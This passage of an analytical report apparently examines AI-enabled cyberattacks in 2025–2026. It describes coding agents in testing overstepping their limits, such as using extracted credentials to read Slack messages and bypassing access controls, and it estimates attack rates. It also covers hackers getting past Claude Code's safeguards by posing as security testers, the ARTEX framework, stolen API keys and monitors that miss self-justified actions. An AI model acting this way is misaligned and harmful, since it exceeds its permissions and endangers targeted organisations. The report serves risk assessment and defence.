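The case would be important evidence if the agent had been an ordinary product with its safeguards on. Help Net Security lists it among incidents in which AI systems went beyond their limits "while being tested", which suggests otherwise, but the article does not describe the agent's safeguards. The confirmation establishes that the agent entered a real government system, but not whether a filter or a production prompt would have prevented it, so the case does not yet support either side of the argument.

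Less serious overreach in everyday work is better documented, though again from a simulation, which OpenAI built from its internal coding tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts behind OpenAI's percentages. In 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags at the higher severity levels and Sol received 73. In one case, Astra extracted a service's login details and used them to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls to create users directly in a database.

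These were coding jobs, not hacking exercises, so they are the closest published approximation to what a customer's agent might do. Astra was flagged about once in every 1,600 tasks. None of the examples Socket describes involved an attack on another organisation, and a worker who did the same things would be disciplined, not arrested. Still, reading messages with borrowed credentials is a small version of what the agents did at Hugging Face. Astra was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although it did better overall.

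### How a rare behaviour adds up

A very low rate can coexist with regular incidents if enough people use a product. The expected number of unrequested attacks is

E = N × t × a,

where N is the number of agent sessions, t is the chance that a session contains a triggering situation, and a is the chance that the agent attacks when it is in one. A triggering situation here means that the agent cannot finish its task by permitted means and can see a way to do it by breaking into something.

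No company publishes N or t, so the numbers below are invented. The example assumes that one session in 10,000 contains a triggering situation. For a, the table uses the rates from AISI's simulation, where the classifiers were off, and the same rates divided by 100, as if the result of OpenAI's rerun applied fully.

| Chance of attacking (a) | Attacks in 10 million sessions | Attacks in 1 billion sessions |
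|---|---|---|
| 29.2% (Astra in AISI's simulation) | 292 | 29,200 |
| 0.292% (Astra, divided by 100) | 2.9 | 292 |
| 6.3% (Sol in AISI's simulation) | 63 | 6,300 |
| 0.063% (Sol, divided by 100) | 0.6 | 63 |

At the protected rate for Astra, about one session in 3.4 million would lead to an attack, so no individual customer would have reason to worry. Yet across 10 million sessions, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − e^(−2.9), or about 95 per cent. A company can therefore be right to tell its customers they are very unlikely to see such behaviour, even if an official is also right to expect it somewhere.

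The figures in the table are probably too high for ordinary work, because AISI's agents had been told to hack and most customers' agents have not. If the lack of that instruction made an attack a thousand times less likely, the protected rate for Astra would give about three attacks in 10 billion sessions. The guess for t could also be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. It will probably rise as agents take on longer jobs and get access to more accounts, because they will meet more obstacles and see more ways around them.

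Another estimate uses the simulated coding tasks, which produced 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks. At that rate, 10 million similar tasks would produce about 6,300. If one flag in a thousand were an attack on an outsider, again an invented proportion, there would be about six attacks. This is close to the protected figure for Astra, but both figures are guesses.

Even a large test cannot rule out rare attacks. If none of the 54,218 coding tasks had contained an attack on an outsider, the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000, using the usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit of three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, 10 million sessions would contain about 550 attacks. Testers would need to simulate around 30 million tasks without an attack to be confident that the rate was below one in 10 million.

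Monitoring reduces the number of successful attacks. A monitor that stopped nine in ten would cut the 2.9 attacks to 0.3. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that such a monitor would fail more often when the model's reasoning has justified its actions as harmless, and those cases may be the most dangerous.

Better numbers should be available without further tests. OpenAI monitors misalignment in Astra's tool-using work for customers, so it can presumably count how many sessions the monitor pauses and how many of those pauses were justified. If OpenAI published these counts per million sessions, with separate figures for Codex and for agents built by other firms, they would give a direct estimate of t × a for the attacks that the monitor catches. Estimating it for the attacks that the monitor misses would still require an audit of a random sample of sessions.

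## Attacks made with released models

Criminals and state-backed hackers already attack organisations with AI models that anyone can buy or download. Their results can be used to check laboratory predictions, because the product, the victim and the attacker's budget are all real. The check is rough because published accounts often omit which model the attackers used and whether any safeguard hindered them.

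### Two campaigns with Claude Code

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, for data theft and extortion. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, the agent worked autonomously and made tactical and strategic decisions, such as which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. Claude Code was available to the public, so the criminal presumably faced its ordinary safeguards, which did not prevent the thefts. Anthropic also described a criminal with little technical skill who used Claude to build ransomware and sell it to others.

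Three months later, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The product's safeguards were on, but the hackers got past them by presenting the operation as legitimate security testing. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented login details, so the hackers had to check its results. Several security researchers questioned the account because Anthropic had not published technical evidence that outsiders could verify.

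Capability tests from that period fit these cases fairly well. On AISI's simulated company network, even Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged fewer than ten of the 32 steps within 10 million tokens. Given that result, one would expect the models of 2025 to need human direction and to fail against most targets, as they did in the espionage campaign.

Refusals were a worse guide to what attackers could do with the product. Claude Code refused when Lin and colleagues asked it to attack a university network, even though they had the university's permission. The criminal and the spies, who had no permission and did not say what they wanted, got it to help with their attacks. A refusal of an open request shows how the product treats people who state their aims.

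### ARTEX

By the autumn of 2026, many attackers were using harnesses built for hacking. The best known is ARTEX, an open-source program that turns a plain-language objective into commands and divides the work among several AI agents. It has no model of its own. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), users connect it to an outside model such as Anthropic's Claude, one of OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek, GLM, Grok or Kimi.

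ARTEX's developer published the tool in July 2026, saying it was for authorised security tests, and withdrew it on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies and a commercial version still circulate. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that the developer denied responsibility for crimes others committed with it.

According to the FBI, attackers have used ARTEX AI agents since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, energy companies and others. A person sets the objective, and the agents then need little help. Some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* also reports the security company CrowdStrike's claim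 that one Chinese group used ARTEX to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

The safeguards on the models seem to have mattered little. Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, were the most common on the ARTEX installations that investigators could link to attackers. The FBI attributes this to the models' capability, low cost and lack of observable guardrails when users describe the work as penetration testing. Attackers can rent such a model or run the published weights themselves. For a product like this, a laboratory test with the safeguards off comes close to showing what the product can do as sold.

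Some attackers do use closed models, but often through somebody else's account. Between 3 October and 5 November, Amazon's decoy systems recorded ARTEX agents stealing credentials for AI services on a large scale. The Vanguard USA reports that the attackers used the stolen keys to pay for the model that searched for more keys. The NCSC also mentions illegal resellers of access. A classifier still works on a stolen account because it checks the content of each request. But a ban locks out the victim of the theft, while the attacker moves on to the next key. Account controls therefore protect less than they would if every customer had one account in their own name.

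### The European Commission and a British ministry

On 22 October 2026, the European Commission detected an attack on its systems. Its spokesperson later confirmed an "AI generated cyber campaign" that misused a publicly available AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He would not name the tool or the attackers. Politico reported that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX. Because ARTEX runs on many models, nobody outside the investigation can tell which model was used or whether any safeguards were active.

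It is also unclear how far the attackers got. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, cites reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. But the Commission took several services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is a poor measure of the attackers' success. The spokesperson said there was no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a smaller breach. The Commission also notified affected individuals.

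Five weeks after that attack began, another hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and most working-age benefits. The department took its online welfare and pension services down, but payments continued. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack", as Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*. Earlier in the same answer, he had said only that the speed and nature of the activity indicated the use of AI tools. Downing Street also said only that these features "suggested" the use of AI that day.

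Burnham did not say whether AI had assisted human hackers or carried out the attack itself. The government has not named a suspect, the AI tools, or the agency that made the assessment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* rightly cautions against treating the assessment as a completed forensic finding. The department had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost, though some affected systems held personal data.

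Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary attack scripts are fast too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90 per cent of AI-enabled attacks look this fast and 30 per cent of other attacks do. If p is the share of all attacks that use AI, the chance that a fast attack used it is

0.9p / (0.9p + 0.3(1 − p)).

This gives a 75 per cent chance that the attack used AI if half of all attacks do, but only 25 per cent if one in ten does. The government may have better evidence that it has not published. Its statements so far make AI involvement plausible, but they provide no evidence about any particular product.

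### Cheap models and old weaknesses

The NCSC observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency named five frameworks besides ARTEX and stressed that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Examples in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* include default or leaked passwords, badly protected programming interfaces and misconfigured infrastructure.

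Attackers mostly chose a cheap model family that is not among the top performers on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, although the strongest models lead those benchmarks by a wide margin. The benchmark results alone would not have predicted this choice, but attackers do not need to write an exploit to get into a system that still has its default password.

The university experiment by Lin and colleagues was a much better forecast, because a good harness made ordinary public models effective on a real network full of mundane weaknesses. ARTEX is much the same combination, used by criminals. Anthropic's study of misuse also supports this. It found that the highest-risk users stood out by the techniques they asked about, and Anthropic expected the software they built around the model to become a better sign of risk. It made no difference whether they used the programming interface or Claude Code,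 which is understandable since both can run an agent.

In an earlier forecast for the period to 2027, the NCSC expected most threat groups outside the top tier to use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and they have. It also expected the most significant development to come from AI-assisted discovery and exploitation of software flaws. The attacks of autumn 2026 do not show this, but investigators may be less likely to notice an attack through an unknown flaw, or to recognise that AI was involved.

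The two agencies disagree somewhat about what the frameworks add. The FBI believes they let people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once. The NCSC thinks a typical attacker could already do everything the frameworks do, and that the gains are in speed, persistence and cost. Both could be right if the FBI is thinking of beginners and the NCSC of experienced criminals. RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots found little benefit for either group on hard tasks, but that result may not apply to agents that run their own commands.

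### What threat reports leave out

Threat reports don't give a success rate to compare with AISI's. A laboratory knows how many times its model tried, but threat reports count the attacks that somebody noticed, and the number of attempts is unknown. The 140 breaches in 11 days that CrowdStrike reported would be alarming if the group had tried 200 targets, and much less so if it had tried 200,000.

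The attacks that defenders notice are also a biased sample. The NCSC says that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may be stealthier. Suppose defenders notice 80 per cent of noisy attacks and 10 per cent of quiet ones (invented figures again), and a report lists 90 noisy attacks and ten quiet ones. The true numbers would be about 112 and 100, so nearly half of all attacks would be quiet, compared with a tenth of those in the report.

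Official totals don't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises of all kinds, more than four times the number of attacks reported to the centre, according to ITPro. That year also ended just before AI-assisted attacks began to rise. The rise may be partly due to closer attention, since defenders who have read a warning about ARTEX will start to look for it.

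Counts of installed attack software are an unreliable measure of how many attacks take place. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November, and the company Infrawatch tracked 10,848 services running attack frameworks on 8,105 machines. Some of these presumably belong to legitimate testers and researchers, and others to attackers who may not have broken into anything yet. The counts also miss careful attackers, who would not leave a panel exposed. The FBI's finding about DeepSeek has a similar gap, because investigators could only examine the installations they found, and groups that hide better may prefer other models.

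The FBI's alert states that a compromise affecting customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup "enabled access to" more than 2,250 downstream tenants (separate customer environments). NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, which summarises the alert, instead describes attempted sign-ins to that many tenants. These are different outcomes, and neither is the same as a successful break-in.

Most of the people who publish these reports also have something at stake. Anthropic competes partly on its reputation for safety, and CrowdStrike, Amazon and Infrawatch sell security services. A victim may find it less embarrassing to blame an advanced AI than a default password. Burnham used the attack on the pensions department to argue for international AI safeguards. These interests don't make the reports false, but they are a reason to give extra weight to the NCSC's message that basic security would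 have prevented nearly everything it has seen, because neither the victims nor the AI companies look better as a result of it.

Threat reports are good evidence that a kind of attack is possible with released models, but poor evidence of how common or successful it is. They also can't establish that a product's safeguards work. Attackers might avoid Astra because of its filters, but they might also avoid it because of its price or because DeepSeek is good enough for their targets.

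### How far behind are open-weight models?

An attacker who runs an open-weight model does not have to get past a provider's safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, which the developer gives up by publishing the weights. Refusals are part of the model, but people who have the weights can often remove them easily. Safeguards hardly impeded AISI's own tests, in which DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but not consistently enough to stop the testers. Callahan's *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (2026) reports a similar result from a joint British and American assessment of another Chinese model, shortly before its weights became public.

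AISI estimated the lag by looking for the closed model that each open model matched and comparing their release dates. It gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and ten runs on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Open-weight model | Short tasks: comparable to | The Last Ones: comparable to | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
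|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (4 months older) | Claude Opus 4.5 (almost 7 months older) | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (5 months older) | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (7 months older) | about $1.19 |

AISI summarises this as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The narrowing looks real but is based on few models. The lag is longer for long attacks than for short tasks. AISI treats its cyber ranges as the weaker evidence because it has only a few, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long attack. It also made no special effort to maximise the open models' performance, so it has probably underestimated them slightly.

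The last column helps explain which models attackers choose. The same run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, 71 times as much as with V4-Pro. If every run used its whole budget, V4-Pro would produce more successes per dollar if it succeeded more than 1/71 as often as Opus 4.5. It might never succeed against a hard target, in which case its lower price wouldn't matter, but it is the sensible choice for attacking thousands of firms with default passwords.

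In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the newsletter writer Uren (2026) argued in June that open models had caught up with closed ones, so it was pointless to debate who should have access to Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's figures show that the gap had narrowed, but the open models it tested matched closed models from before the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Restricting the strongest closed models still gives defenders some months, and AISI describes this lag as time to prepare. Uren's argument is stronger against the hope that restrictions would keep such abilities from criminals permanently.

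### Astra's abilities without Astra's safeguards

Peter Haigh's forecast of Astra-level open models during 2027 assumed a lag of four to six months. Adding AISI's two estimates of the lag to the release dates of closed models gives the following rough calendar:

| Closed model | Released | Open equivalent at a lag of 4–7 months | Open equivalent at a lag of 6–10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August–November 2026 | October 2026–February 2027 |
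| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January–April 2027 | March–July 2027 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March–June 2027 | May–September 2027 |

Haigh's forecast does not depend on the shorter lag, since an open equivalent of the first Astra would arrive before the end of 2027 even if it took almost 16 months. It could still fail because it assumes that open developers will reproduce a sudden jump about as quickly as they reproduced steady progress, which AISI explicitly declined to assume. The first row will be an early test. If the shorter lag still holds, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview should exist by December 2026, but AISI published its comparison in July, too early to show whether one does.

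Developers may also withhold the weights of their most capable models, or governments may prevent their release. "Comparable" could mean comparable on short tasks only. Since open models lag further behind on long attacks, they could become able to take over a network like Zero Energy some months after they can write Astra's exploits.

If such a model does appear, tests with the safeguards off will describe it much better than they describe Astra. For an open model, an attacker's success rate is nearly the same with the safeguards on as with them off:

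R(on, attacker, released) ≈ R(off, attacker, released).

With released models, the main remaining differences between laboratory tests and real attacks are those between testers and attackers and between simulated and real networks. Attackers can close part of the first gap by training an open model further on their own material. The second remains because companies still have security teams defending their networks. Attackers also need computing power, which criminals can rent or steal, as they already steal access to models.

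AISI's December 2026 result is thus a poor guide to what a ChatGPT subscriber can do that month, but a reasonable early warning of what a competent criminal may be able to do in 2027 or soon after. OpenAI can tighten Astra's filters within days if somebody finds a way past them, but no developer can recall an open model once people have copied it. Haigh therefore addresses his advice to possible victims. According to Help Net Security, he tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.
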